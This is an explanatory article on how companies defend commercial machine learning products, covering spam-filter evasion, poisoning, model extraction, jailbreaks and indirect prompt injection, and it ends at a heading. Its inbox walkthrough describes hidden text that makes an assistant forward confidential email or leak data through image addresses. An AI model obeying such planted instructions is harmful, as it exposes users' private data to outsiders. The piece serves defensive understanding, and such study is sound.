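# How companies defend commercial machine learning products against attack

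## What counts as an attack on a machine learning product

A machine learning product relies at least partly on a model trained on data, rather than only on rules written by programmers. Examples include Gmail's spam filter, antivirus programs that score files for signs of malware, services that match a face to a driving licence, and assistants such as Microsoft 365 Copilot that read a customer's email and documents. Many of these products keep people from money or information they want, which gives those people a motive to fool, corrupt, copy or take over the product.

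Companies that sell machine learning products, among them Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Amazon, defend them with both ordinary security practices and newer techniques. They attack their own products to find faults, train the models to resist attacks, put filters around them and restrict what they can do. Each measure makes a product less accurate, slower or less useful, and most of the published figures on how well the measures work come from the companies themselves.

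Researchers call the study of these attacks adversarial machine learning. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025), which publishes a vocabulary for the field, limits it to attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of the model. Attacks on the platform that hosts the model belong to traditional cybersecurity. Rewording an email until a spam filter passes it is an attack on the model, while stealing an administrator's password and deleting the filter is an ordinary intrusion. Real incidents often involve both kinds of attack.

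### Why a model is harder to repair than a program

In July 2001 the Code Red worm spread through Microsoft's web server software. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020), a Microsoft study of industry practice, traces the worm to an error in a single line of code. Normally, an engineer fixes a software flaw by finding and correcting the faulty line, and the company ships the correction, often on the monthly "Patch Tuesday".

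A trained model's behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called parameters, that a training program adjusted until the outputs matched the examples well enough. The model is then right on most inputs but wrong on some that nobody can list in advance. Attackers try to find those inputs or increase their number. Retraining removes some errors but shifts others to different inputs. Siva Kumar and colleagues wrote that it was unclear how a company would confirm that a "patched" model performed as well as the old one without sharing its weaknesses, since attacks built against one model often work on another. Cryptographers can prove some of their algorithms secure under stated conditions, but NIST notes that no comparable proofs exist for the widely used machine learning algorithms, so most defences are in use because they appear to work.

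In 2019, two researchers at Skylight Cyber, a security firm in Sydney, studied CylancePROTECT, an antivirus product that used a model to score files. They found that the model relied heavily on strings (runs of readable text inside a file) and was strongly biased in favour of one particular game, as TechTarget's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass* reported. Appending a selected list of strings to a malicious file changed its score enough to avoid detection. An attacker did not need to rewrite the malware itself, according to CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws.

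SecurityWeek quoted BlackBerry Cylance's explanation that manipulating one type of feature (a measurable property of the file) could, in limited circumstances, lead the model to an incorrect conclusion. *BlackBerry Cylance Resolution on Bypass Disclosure*, a notice to customers from the reseller Integrity360, lists three changes. The company added tamper checks to the code that reads files, strengthened the model to detect when certain features carried disproportionate weight, and removed the features most open to tampering. Removing features presumably made it harder for the model to separate good files from bad, since features are normally included for that purpose. BlackBerry Cylance (2019) said that it was on its sixth generation of models and could adapt quickly. That may be true, but the fix involved partly redesigning how the product judges files, which is a different kind of work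 from correcting a line of code.

### The main kinds of attack

Evasion means altering an input so that a deployed model misjudges it. In *Attacks against machine learning* (2018), Bursztein, who then led anti-abuse research at Google, describes a spammer who noticed that Gmail displayed only the last of several identical multipart attachments in an email. The spammer added an invisible first part filled with the names of reputable web domains. The reader saw only an advertisement, but the filter also received the domain names, which were meant to make the email look reputable.

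Poisoning means corrupting the data a model learns from so that it later behaves as the attacker wants. Gmail's spam filter, for example, learns partly from users who mark messages as spam or not spam. Spammer groups tried to exploit this by reporting huge numbers of their own messages as "not spam". Bursztein counted at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. In a better-known case, Microsoft suspended its Tay chatbot after a poisoning attack.

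Model extraction means copying a model's abilities by querying it at scale and training another model on the answers. When the target is a large language model (a model trained on vast amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives), companies call this a distillation attack. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, showed how little it could take with the simpler models that cloud companies then hosted for paying customers. Many of those models were logistic regressions, which take a list of d numbers x and return a confidence value

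p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + β))

where the weights w and the constant β are the secret. Rearranged, this gives ln(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + β, an ordinary linear equation with d + 1 unknowns. An attacker who sends d + 1 random queries and reads the confidence values will very probably have enough equations to solve for the whole model.

Tramèr and colleagues copied a model on Amazon's service exactly, using 650 queries in 70 seconds. Copying a decision tree hosted by BigML, a smaller provider, took 4,013 queries, which would have cost between about 40 cents and 20 dollars at BigML's minimum charge. The researchers attacked models they had trained in their own accounts, so no customer lost anything. They also tested the obvious countermeasure of returning only the label, without the confidence value. Extraction still produced copies that agreed with the original on more than 99% of inputs for several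 kinds of model, but it needed up to 100 times as many queries.

These three classes apply to any kind of model. Language models have a further problem because people operate them by writing in plain language, which an attacker can also do. A jailbreak is a user's own input that gets a model to break the rules its maker set. Ho's December 2024 Microsoft article, *Safeguarding AI against 'jailbreaks' and other prompt attacks*, gives the example of a customer service tool coaxed into producing offensive content. In indirect prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in content that a model reads for a user, and the model follows them. For example, a job applicant might hide text in a CV telling the employer's screening tool to approve the candidate for interview.

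The difference matters to a company because it changes who needs protecting. The person who jailbreaks a chatbot is the attacker, and the attack harms the company's reputation or the people affected by the output. In an indirect injection, the victim is a user who only asked for help with a document. Jailbreaks are better known, but Ho considers indirect attacks the greater risk because they can give outsiders access to privileged information.

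Attackers also combine classes of attack. A copied spam filter is useful partly because a spammer can test messages against it in private. NIST records a case in which researchers trained a copy of the email protection system of Proofpoint, a security company, studied it, and applied what they learned to the real product.

### One email in an inbox

Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise the morning's email. One message looks like an enquiry from a vendor, but it also contains instructions in white text on a white background to forward every email containing the word "confidential" to an outside address before doing anything else. Anthropic used nearly the same example when it released its model Claude Opus 4.5, except that its user asked for draft replies to meeting requests.

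The assistant's software first fetches the emails, including the lines hidden in white text, which a person can't see but a program reads like any other text. It then combines the product maker's standing instructions, the user's request and the contents of the emails into one piece of text, which it passes to the model. Microsoft's July 2025 account, *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks*, identifies this combining of trusted and untrusted text as the source of the problem.

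The model then predicts a likely next token (a word or fragment of a word) from all the text so far, and then the next. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that there is no distinction inside a language model between data and instructions. The planted sentence is worded as an instruction, and the model learned in training to continue such text by complying. If it complies here, its output includes a request to the mail program to forward the confidential messages. The software carries out that request with the user's own permissions, since it has no others. The user gets a summary and may not notice that the messages were forwarded.

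David C compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an old attack in which somebody types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent SQL injection completely by using a parameterised query, which sends the command and the data to the database separately so that the data can never run as a command. A language model has no equivalent separation. Developers can mark the emails as untrusted, or train the model to give less weight to instructions inside them, but these steps only make an attack less likely to succeed. He proposes thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a component that an outsider can trick into using privileges the outsider lacks.

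Some people at the companies have been less pessimistic. Ken Archer, a Microsoft product manager whom Ho interviewed in 2024, blamed the same single stream of text, but the article said that newer model architectures were expected to improve on it. Seven months later, Microsoft called indirect prompt injection an inherent risk of modern language models and said it does not rely on being able to block every injection. In December 2025, David C wrote that there was a good chance nobody would ever fix the problem the way programmers fixed SQL injection.

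What the attacker gains depends on what the assistant can do. The most widely demonstrated gain is exfiltration, the sending of private data out of a system to an attacker, which is possible even if the assistant has no email tool. Microsoft describes a method that uses images. The planted text gets the model to include in its answer an image whose web address points to the attacker's server and contains the stolen data. The user's browser requests the image in order to display it, which sends the data to the attacker without a click. Because the attack uses both the model's output and normal browser behaviour, a defender who looks only at the model or only at the software will miss part of it. The EchoLeak attack, which exploited a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers disclosed in 2025, also began with an email.

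The attacker's other gain is getting the product to take unintended actions. An assistant that can send messages might send a phishing link to the user's colleagues, and the message would pass the usual checks for forged senders because it came from the user's account. An assistant that can run code might run the attacker's code. Products in which a model takes actions as well as answering are called agents, and a successful injection can misuse any ability a company gives them. Microsoft treats an injection as a security vulnerability only when it has a security impact, such as a leak or an unintended action, because all text in a prompt is there to influence the output.

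### Rates, persistence and guarantees

Because models fail with some probability, companies report how well their defences work as an attack success rate, the share of attacks in a test that achieve their aim. With Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic published rates for its browser agent, Claude for Chrome, against an internal attacking program. The attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time against the model alone, 7.6% with the safeguards from the product's first preview, and 1.4% with improved safeguards.

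An attack success rate means little without the number of attempts allowed and the kind of attacker. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. For p of 1% and k of 100, that is about 63%. Real attempts are not independent, because some targets resist every attempt while others fail on the first, so the formula is only a guide. But it shows why a rate that sounds negligible may not be. Anthropic wrote that a 1% rate "still represents meaningful risk".

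The choice of test matters as much. For the Cylance bypass, Skylight reported success on all of the top ten malware programs for May 2019 and on close to 90% of a larger sample of 384. CERT/CC's note gives a rate of about 85%, and 50% from Cylance's internal testing. CERT/CC sensibly concluded that the disagreement hardly mattered, because at any of these rates an attacker would need little effort to find a working bypass.

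Anthropic's test used an adaptive attacker, meaning one that sees how a defence responds and changes the attack accordingly. The attacker had 100 attempts in each environment and could combine techniques already known to work. Defences that look strong against a fixed list of old attacks often fail against an adaptive attacker. NIST describes a history of published defences that researchers tested against weak attackers and stronger attackers later broke. One study got past 13 of them. A success rate from a fixed list is therefore best treated as a lower bound on what a determined person would achieve.

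In a July 2025 account, Microsoft divides defences by what they can guarantee. A probabilistic defence makes an attack less likely to succeed without ruling it out. Microsoft's example of a detector is Prompt Shields, a classifier it trained on known injection techniques. A classifier is a separate model that filters inputs or outputs by labelling them harmful or harmless. In the inbox case, Prompt Shields might flag the white text, but it might miss the text if the attacker found a phrasing unlike those in its training data.

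A deterministic defence is a fixed rule outside the model that blocks a given action whatever the model outputs. When the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported that injected text could leak data through the web addresses of images, Microsoft took steps to block this deterministically. If the software refuses to load images from unknown servers, this attack always fails, even if the attacker fully controls the model's output.

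Microsoft prefers deterministic defences where possible because they offer what it calls "hard guarantees", but those guarantees are narrow. Blocking untrusted images, for example, doesn't stop an assistant from forwarding email, and banning forwarding would remove a feature the customer may have bought the product for. Nobody has yet found a deterministic way to detect injections in general, which Microsoft calls an open research challenge. The company therefore also uses probabilistic defences, for attacks that no acceptable rule would block.

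### From spam filters to agents

Spam filters were the first machine learning products to face constant attack from the public. In 2004, researchers showed how to construct messages that evaded the simple linear models then in use. In *The War Against Spam* (2007), Google engineers Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen reported that the source and content of messages could change hourly during a dedicated campaign, such as a phishing attack on one bank's customers. The engineers had also given up useful features to keep information from spammers. For example, sorting the spam folder by how suspicious each message looked would have helped users find misfiled mail, but it would have helped spammers with test accounts even more.

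In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, gave an early demonstration of poisoning. They showed that an attacker who controlled only 1% of the training messages could make SpamBayes, a learning spam filter, useless. According to NIST, the attacker sends spam stuffed with words from legitimate email, and the filter learns to associate those words with spam. False positives (legitimate messages flagged as spam) then rise until the user gives up on the filter.

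The next wave of attacks, from about 2016, targeted models that companies hosted in the cloud. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) set out to fool an image model without knowing its internals. They started with a handful of images, for example ten of each handwritten digit, and had the target label them. They trained a substitute model on those labels, used it to generate new images near the points where its answers changed, and had the target label these too. After several rounds, the boundaries between the substitute's classes roughly matched the target's. The researchers then used their full access to the substitute to find slight changes to images that would fool it, and tested the altered images on the target. Models hosted by MetaMind, Amazon and Google misclassified 84.24%, 96.19% and 88.94% of them, respectively.

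Those percentages are old, and they came from favourable conditions. The researchers had set up the target models in their own accounts, on services that trained a model from whatever data the customer supplied. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) describes an attack on a harder target, Google's Cloud Vision API, a finished product that Google had trained on large amounts of its own data. The paper notes that when the attacker wants one particular wrong answer, attacks built on a substitute model transfer less easily to models trained on large datasets. The Cylance bypass in 2019 was evidence that a security product sold to businesses could fail in much the same way.

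Most of these were researchers' demonstrations. Fewer attacks by real attackers are on record from the period, and they were less sophisticated. ID.me, a service that checks identities by face for US state agencies, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool it in the second half of 2020, when fraudsters were after pandemic unemployment benefits. They wore masks, used deepfakes, or presented pictures and videos of other people. NIST also cites a study of a commercial phishing-page detector, which examined 4,600 samples that the detector's image model had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, and showed no sign of using the mathematical optimisation common in the research literature. This is decent evidence that simple techniques were common, but weaker evidence that sophisticated ones were rare, because the sample excluded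 any evasion successful enough that the model did not mark it as uncertain.

Chatbots, and then agents, changed both the skill an attack requires and its rewards. The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. An attacker can now try a sentence in an email, without a substitute model or any mathematics. A browser agent is even more exposed, because every page, advertisement and embedded document it loads may contain planted text, and it can click buttons and fill in forms after reading them. By July 2025, indirect prompt injection was among the most widely used techniques in the AI vulnerabilities that outsiders reported to Microsoft.

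David C sees a precedent in SQL injection, which became public in the 1990s, peaked around 2010 and became rare only after a decade of breaches pushed developers into safer habits. He fears a similar wave of attacks as companies build language models into most of their applications. Unlike developers working with language models, database programmers had a complete fix, though many neglected to apply it.

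## How prepared companies are and whom they make responsible

To use the defences available to it, a company first needs someone who knows about the attacks and has the job of dealing with them. Several groups have asked companies about this since 2020. Most of the people they questioned work at firms that buy machine learning or build on it, rather than at the few that sell the largest models. Nearly all the data is self-reported.

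### What 28 organisations told Microsoft

For their 2020 study of industry practice, Siva Kumar and colleagues interviewed people at 28 organisations, 18 of which had more than 1,000 employees. At each, they spoke to the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for securing the infrastructure, who were sometimes the same person. Sixteen organisations built their models with public toolkits such as TensorFlow and PyTorch, ten relied on a cloud company's machine learning service, and two built everything from scratch.

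All 28 organizations said that the security of their AI systems mattered to the business. Only five had a working knowledge of adversarial machine learning, and only six, all of them large companies or government bodies, were ready to assign staff to it. One security analyst worried mainly about malware and phishing emails aimed at particular employees, and said that attacks on models looked "futuristic".

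The study's best-known figure appears in two versions. In the introduction, the researchers wrote that 25 of the 28 organisations lacked the right tools to secure their machine learning, but in the detailed results they gave 22 of 25, because three government bodies had not answered the question satisfactorily. They probably reached the first figure by counting those three as unprepared. Both shares are just under nine in ten.

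The researchers also asked each organisation to choose the attack that would hurt it most. Ten chose poisoning and six chose model stealing. Four chose model inversion, which reconstructs training data from a model's answers, and four chose backdoors, a form of poisoning that plants a hidden trigger in the model. Three chose membership inference, which reveals whether a particular record was in the training data, and two chose evasion. These votes add up to 29, one more than the reported number of organisations, but the extra vote does not change which attack came first. The study's list of organisations by industry also adds up to 29, so the researchers may have dropped an organisation from the total but left it in both tables.

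Siva Kumar and colleagues suggest that poisoning ranked first because people remembered Tay, which one financial technology company mentioned when explaining its answer. The ranking reflects people's worries more than the attacks they were facing. Evasion came last among the attacks that received any votes, although spammers had been using it for well over a decade.

The sample leaned towards cybersecurity, healthcare, government and finance, left out startups, and came mostly from the United States and Europe. Organisations in those fields should be more alert to attacks than most, so a broader sample might well have been less prepared.

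### Later surveys of practitioners

In *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) asked 139 practitioners whether they had ever encountered a circumvention of their AI systems, and 24 (17.3%) said yes. The researchers found that only five of the replies clearly described attacks on a model, three of them evasion and two poisoning. Even then, the two people who reported image-recognition errors in autonomous vehicles doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose. In the more detailed poisoning case, a partner's employees who were labelling training data feared that automation would replace them, and stalled or sabotaged the work. Of the other 19 replies, nine gave too little detail to classify, six described data breaches, and four described ordinary intrusions, such as criminals using the company's computers to mine cryptocurrency.

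Grosse and colleagues then looked for what predicts the use of defences. They counted how many of seven kinds of measure, such as documentation, fail-safe plans and incident response, each organisation had in place. People reported more measures if they had experienced a circumvention, expected to become a target, said they knew about adversarial machine learning, or worked in an organisation that was further along in using machine learning. Company size made no detectable difference, which is surprising, since a large company can more easily spare the staff.

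The link between attacks and defences could run in either direction. An attack may lead a company to add defences, or a company with more defences, especially monitoring, may notice more of the attacks against it. None of the factors the researchers tested, including industry and company size, predicted which companies would encounter an attack.

The researchers recruited participants through their own contacts and online communities. Nine people declined after seeing the questionnaire, usually because they felt they knew too little or that the topic did not concern them, so the sample probably overstates awareness. Up to 35 participants were academics without industry experience, which may have lowered the number of attacks reported. As a check, the researchers included an invented attack in which tampered training data deletes the model. On average, participants rated it much less relevant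 than the real attacks, but some called it highly relevant.

By 2025, far more organisations were reporting attacks. The research firm Gartner (2025) surveyed 302 cybersecurity leaders between March and May. Of these, 32% said their organisation had experienced a prompt-based attack on an AI application in the previous 12 months, and 29% reported an attack on the infrastructure behind their generative AI applications. Attacks probably did increase, since companies had deployed many more chatbots and assistants by then. But about four in five of the incidents first reported to Grosse and colleagues turned out not to be clear attacks on a model, and the same might be true of some incidents reported to Gartner if someone checked the details.

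*Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, February 2026) reports results from 12 professionals and 15 students. Five of the professionals had encountered security vulnerabilities in machine learning projects. Professionals with a security background were more concerned about attacks on models, but a machine learning background was not linked to greater concern. About two thirds of the professionals expected security practices to affect a model's accuracy, and fewer expected an effect on speed or overall performance.

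The study compares industry and academia less than its title suggests, because the two groups answered different questions. The professionals, some of whom the researchers recruited at a 2023 conference for women in cybersecurity, described their work. The students, all enthusiasts for security or hacking competitions, tried two training games in which they fed data to a chatbot that learned from it. Only one student had learned about adversarial machine learning from such competitions, while nine had learned about attacks on websites. Because there were only 12 professionals, one changed answer moves a percentage by about eight points, so the study is useful mainly as a source of ideas to test on larger samples.

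### Whether readiness has improved

The best evidence of change comes from a question the World Economic Forum asked in two successive years. Its *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* reports that 64% of organisations had a process for assessing the security of AI tools before deploying them, up from 37% a year earlier. That includes 40% that reviewed the tools periodically and 24% that checked them only once. About a third of organisations had no process.

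The later survey ran from August to October 2025 and had 804 qualified respondents in 92 countries, among them 316 chief information security officers and 105 chief executives, as the World Economic Forum explains in its account of the method. The survey behind the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2025* (2025) had only 321. If both samples were random, the standard error of the difference would be

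√(0.37 × 0.63 / 321 + 0.64 × 0.36 / 804) ≈ 0.03

or about 3 percentage points. The actual difference is 27 points, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. The samples were not random, however, and a change in who answered could account for part of the rise. A "process" might also mean anything from a form that the vendor fills in to several weeks of attacks by specialists.

Surveys about particular measures give much lower figures. For *Cybersecurity Budgets Are Growing Fast. AI Threats Are Growing Faster* (2026), BCG surveyed 302 security chiefs in March 2026. According to its summary, only 41% had formal AI governance policies, 23% monitored or logged their agents, and fewer than 20% used any detection of prompt injection. Only 70 of the 302 answered this part of the survey, so a figure near 20% has a margin of error of roughly nine points either way. BCG adds that companies with many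 such controls suffered much less from AI-related threats, but it compared 18 respondents with 26, and a company with money for seven controls probably differs from the others in many ways.

In *CISO data reveals temporary AI risk confidence*, the security research firm IANS reports that 66% of organisations had a dedicated AI policy, but 71% had not tested their AI systems at all. A 2026 survey of US security leaders by Pentera, which sells testing products and so has an interest in the result, found that only 11% had tools designed specifically to protect AI systems. In Microsoft's 2020 interviews, three of the 25 organisations that answered, or 12%, said that they secured their machine learning. The 11% and 12% figures come from different questions and different kinds of company, so their similarity is poor evidence that nothing changed between 2020 and 2026.

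Companies have therefore very probably improved at checking AI tools before using them. There is no comparable evidence for testing and defending those tools, because none of the later surveys repeats the 2020 questions. The task has also grown since 2020. A company that could have called itself prepared then by protecting one fraud-detection model may now run agents that read its email.

### The Security Development Lifecycle

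Siva Kumar and colleagues also asked what companies would need to change in the routine they already use to build secure software. That routine, the Security Development Lifecycle, grew out of Microsoft's response to the Code Red worm. In January 2002, six months after the outbreak, Microsoft stopped developing new software for two months and paired security experts with developers to fix every known security flaw.

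Its main idea is to spread security checks over the whole life of a product instead of inspecting it at the end. Developers first work out which attacks would do the most harm. They follow coding rules that prevent known mistakes, and run tools that search the code for any that remain. An independent team may then attack the product. After release, the company tracks reported flaws, responds to incidents and releases fixes.

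According to Siva Kumar and colleagues, the number of reported vulnerabilities fell by 45% between Windows XP and Windows Vista, and by 91% between the 2000 and 2005 versions of Microsoft's SQL Server database. These are a Microsoft team's figures for Microsoft products, and comparing two versions can't separate the effect of the routine from that of other changes. By 2020, 122 organisations used some form of the routine, including Google, IBM, Facebook and Netflix, and all 28 organisations in the interviews knew of it.

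The researchers listed 12 gaps that appear when a company applies the routine to machine learning. One is in the search for mistakes in code. A static analysis tool reads a program without running it, maps the paths that execution could take, and flags patterns that programmers know to be dangerous. It can check the code around a model, but the model's own weaknesses are in its parameters, where no known pattern marks a bad number. Tools that run attacks against a finished model existed in 2020, but they concentrated on evasion. The researchers wanted them to also cover model stealing and attacks on the privacy of training data.

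Another gap was in logging. An operating system logs events such as the start of a new program and sends them to a central system, where analysts look for anything unusual. Machine learning systems had no agreed list of events worth logging, so analysts could not see what was happening inside them. Siva Kumar and colleagues proposed testing the logs by running the attacks that the organisation fears most and checking that each one leaves a trace.

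Analysts also lacked shared knowledge about attacks on machine learning. For ordinary intrusions they can consult ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques run by the non-profit MITRE. The researchers asked for an equivalent for machine learning, and MITRE has since published one, called ATLAS. They also wanted researchers to register models' flaws in the public database that numbers software vulnerabilities, although nobody knew how to score their severity. Other gaps included how to contain an attack on a model, investigate it afterwards and repair the model.

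The routine suits machine learning in one respect, because it accepts imperfect measures where the consequences are small. An outdated random number generator is unacceptable for protecting secrets, but a programmer can still use it to number the processes on a computer. By the same principle, a company could use a weak defence for a film recommender and require a stronger one for a product that approves payments. But someone has to make that judgement for each product, and in most of the 28 organisations neither the developer nor the security specialist knew the attacks well enough to do this.

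### Where companies place the work

Large technology companies already had several teams that could reasonably be given the job of defending machine learning products. An abuse team watches accounts and traffic for spam, fraud and other misuse. A product security team reviews designs and fixes vulnerabilities. A red team, made up of people or programs, attacks a product to find its faults before others do. Many companies also have a policy group or review board that decides which uses of a product are acceptable.

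Attacks on models don't clearly belong to any one of these teams. If planted text makes an assistant leak a customer's documents, the result looks like an ordinary vulnerability, and product security would handle it. If a user jailbreaks a chatbot to write scam messages, the abuse team has the relevant experience. In both cases the fix may involve retraining the model, which only the people who build it can do.

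Anti-abuse specialists such as Bursztein were responsible for defending Google's spam filters long before the company had an AI red team. Google publicly introduced that team in July 2023 and said that it worked closely with the company's conventional red teams but also included people who understood machine learning. Nvidia described a similar team that year, which combined data scientists with offensive security specialists.

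Anthropic gives a single team tasks that many other companies would divide among an abuse team, a testing team and a policy office. The company's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a Safeguards team of specialists in policy, enforcement, product, data science, threat intelligence and engineering. The team writes the rules on how customers may use Claude, tests new models against them, and works with the people who train the models. It also investigates accounts and runs the classifiers that monitor live conversations.

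This arrangement helped when Anthropic was preparing to launch a tool that lets Claude operate a computer. In tests before the launch, the team concluded that the tool could help people produce and distribute spam. Before release, it built new detection methods, a way to switch the tool off for accounts that showed signs of misuse, and protections for users against prompt injection. If the testers had been on a separate team, they would have had to persuade the abuse team to make those changes before the launch date. Anthropic says that the group's classifiers must also process trillions of tokens while limiting both computing costs and action against harmless content.

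A single team also has the disadvantage of judging its own defences. Siva Kumar and colleagues divide the work between developers, who estimate how much damage an attack would do, and an independent security team, which attempts the attack to find out how likely it is to succeed. Anthropic's account lists the Safeguards team's skills and tasks but not the executive the team reports to, so outsiders cannot judge how independent its testers are.

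Such reporting lines are seldom public. OpenAI is a partial exception. In September 2024 it turned its Safety and Security Committee into an oversight committee of the board, with the power to delay a launch. The committee gives safety staff somewhere to take a disagreement with a product team, but its existence doesn't show who settles everyday disagreements.

Microsoft spreads the work more widely. Its Security Response Center, which handles reports from outside researchers, published the July 2025 account of the company's defences against prompt injection. Microsoft also has an AI red team. In 2020, Siva Kumar and colleagues thanked the security engineering group of Aether, Microsoft's internal advisory body on AI, which suggests that the early work involved more than one department.

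Sources conflict on whether Facebook or Microsoft had the first AI red team. Siva Kumar and colleagues, all Microsoft employees, wrote in 2020 that Facebook was first and that other companies had not explored the area. Microsoft has since dated its own AI red team to 2018. The 2020 paper supports its statement about Facebook only by citing a paper on a dataset of deepfakes (realistic fake videos made with machine learning), which Facebook researchers released in October 2019. At most, that citation shows that a Facebook team existed by then. Microsoft's date is therefore earlier, but only Microsoft's own statement supports it, and its employees oddly didn't mention the team in their 2020 paper. Perhaps a small group began the work in 2018 and was only later called a red team.

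Companies that buy AI products often have not decided who is responsible for securing them, either. *A Lack of AI Governance Leads to Additional Security Risks* (Sutherland, 2025) reports a survey by Acuvity, which sells AI security products. Chief information officers led AI security at 29% of organisations, chief data officers at 17% and infrastructure teams at 15%. Chief information security officers, who normally run security, came fourth with 14.5%. A chief information officer is usually responsible for introducing new technology, so at many of these organisations the person pressing for adoption may also decide how much protection the technology needs.

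IANS's *AI Governance is Advancing While the Attack Surface Expands* (2026) describes how security teams became responsible for AI tools that others had already chosen and deployed. IANS and Artico Search, a recruitment firm, surveyed 113 security chiefs in April and May 2026 and compared those who felt optimistic about managing AI risk over the next two years with those who felt pessimistic. *CISOs say AI risk falls with stronger security programmes* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that 74% of the optimists said their company had clearly defined who owned AI governance, against 40% of the pessimists. The optimists were also more likely to control the AI security budget (81% against 50%) and to have a fully staffed team (41% against 9%).

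These are correlations between opinions. An optimistic security chief may rate both the company's organisation and its prospects more highly, and nobody checked whether the optimists' companies suffered fewer attacks. The result is still plausible, because someone with a budget and staff can act on a warning. Companies may find it harder to acquire knowledge than to assign responsibility. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, reports persistent skills gaps and a limited understanding of risks specific to AI. Kakkad and colleagues' small sample fits this pattern, since experience in machine learning alone was not associated with greater concern about attacks.

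### Who is responsible when several companies are involved

Responsibility for security is harder to assign when a product passes through several companies. Cloud computing has an established way to divide it. Amazon's cloud division tells customers that it is responsible for security "of" the cloud, meaning its buildings, machines and networks, while they are responsible for security "in" the cloud, meaning their own data, accounts and settings. This works fairly well because each side controls different things, and the two can usually tell whose part failed after a breach.

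A language model makes that boundary less clear. In the email assistant example from the previous section, one company may have trained the model, while another hosts it, a third built the assistant and a fourth uses it. Whether the assistant follows a planted instruction to forward confidential messages depends on decisions by all four.

| Company | What it controls | What it usually cannot see or change |
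|---|---|---|
| Model supplier | Training, and how well the model resists planted instructions | Which tools the builder connects, and what is in the customer's mailbox |
| Cloud host | Machines, access keys, logs and optional filters | Which actions would be abnormal for this assistant |
| Application builder | Standing instructions, tools, and how the product displays answers | The model's parameters, and how sensitive each customer's data is |
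| Customer | Which mailboxes to connect, and which employees and features to allow | The model, the filters and the assistant's code |

The supplier can make the model less likely to follow the planted sentence, but can't guarantee that it won't. The host can offer a filter that might detect the attack. The builder is in the best position to apply a deterministic defence, such as asking for the user's approval before the assistant forwards anything outside the company. That makes the assistant more annoying to use, so the builder has a reason to hope the supplier's training is enough. The customer can keep the most sensitive mailboxes disconnected, but then the people with the most confidential correspondence, often senior managers, lose the assistant.

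Siva Kumar and colleagues found that customers relied on others for security. One organisation that used a hosted service said it expected the provider "to provide these robust algorithms and platforms". Many security analysts assumed that public machine learning toolkits were secure against attacks on models because large companies such as Google and Facebook published them. That assumption is often reasonable for ordinary software, since a company that distributes a widely used library can test it once for everybody. A toolkit for building models can't be made safe in advance in the same way, because the weakness arises when the customer trains a model on its own data.

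Builders can make the same mistake when they read published test results. In Anthropic's test of its browser agent, far fewer attacks succeeded with the product's improved safeguards than against the model alone. A builder who connects the same model to its own browser doesn't get those safeguards. The attack success rate for the model alone is a more relevant starting point for that builder, but even that rate came from Anthropic's test environments and choice of tools. A builder who quotes the rate with safeguards to its customers would be promising protection that nobody has supplied.

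Other companies may join the chain after the original tests. An earlier IANS and Artico benchmark, which Lagonsin also reported, found that 74% of AI environments drew data from outside through plug-ins and similar connections, while 29% of organisations had carried out adversarial testing. Each connection is another place where an attacker can plant text. The assistant's builder and the plug-in's maker may never have tested the two products together. A new version of the model creates a similar gap, because the builder's earlier test results are for the old version.

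Permissions can pile up in the same way. The World Economic Forum warns that without strong governance, agents can accumulate excessive privileges. One department might give an agent access to the calendar and another to the customer database. Each decision is sensible on its own, but an attacker who takes over the agent gets access to both, and neither department may have considered the combination.

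Telling all four companies to defend against everything would not solve the problem either. If each added a filter that wrongly blocked 1% of harmless messages, and the filters made their mistakes independently, together they would block 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 3.9%, of harmless messages. In practice the filters would share some mistakes, so the figure would be lower, but they would also miss some of the same attacks. Four filters also cost more and take longer than one, and a user whose message is blocked may not know which company to complain to.

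A better division of responsibility makes each company answerable for the risks in the part of the system it controls, and requires it to tell the others which risks it has not addressed. For the email assistant, the supplier would publish how often the model obeys planted instructions when nothing outside the model protects it. The builder would decide which actions need the user's approval and would retest the whole product after each new model or plug-in. The customer would use what both companies disclose to decide which data the assistant may read. This arrangement depends on suppliers publishing unflattering figures, which not all of them do.

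Somebody also needs the authority to switch the product off. *The AI Security Gap*, from ISACA, a professional association for auditors and security staff, argues that an organisation is less resilient than it appears on paper if it cannot quickly say who can halt an AI process, under what conditions and how fast. With the email assistant, all four companies might be able to stop the leak, but each would disrupt the service differently. The supplier or the host could cut off access to the model, which might disable the assistant for all the builder's customers. The builder could remove the forwarding feature for all of its customers, while the affected customer could disconnect only its own mailboxes. Disconnecting the mailboxes causes the least disruption, but the customer can do it only if it knows about the attack and has already decided who may give the order.

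## Choosing which attacks to defend against

The person responsible for a product's security has to decide which attacks matter. Defending equally against all of them would make most products slow and irritating to use, and would probably cost more than the company could afford. Companies choose through threat modelling, in which a team works out what could go wrong with a product, how bad it would be and what to do about it. Software companies did this long before they sold machine learning. The steps are much the same for a machine learning model, but the team has more to write down.

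### The procedure

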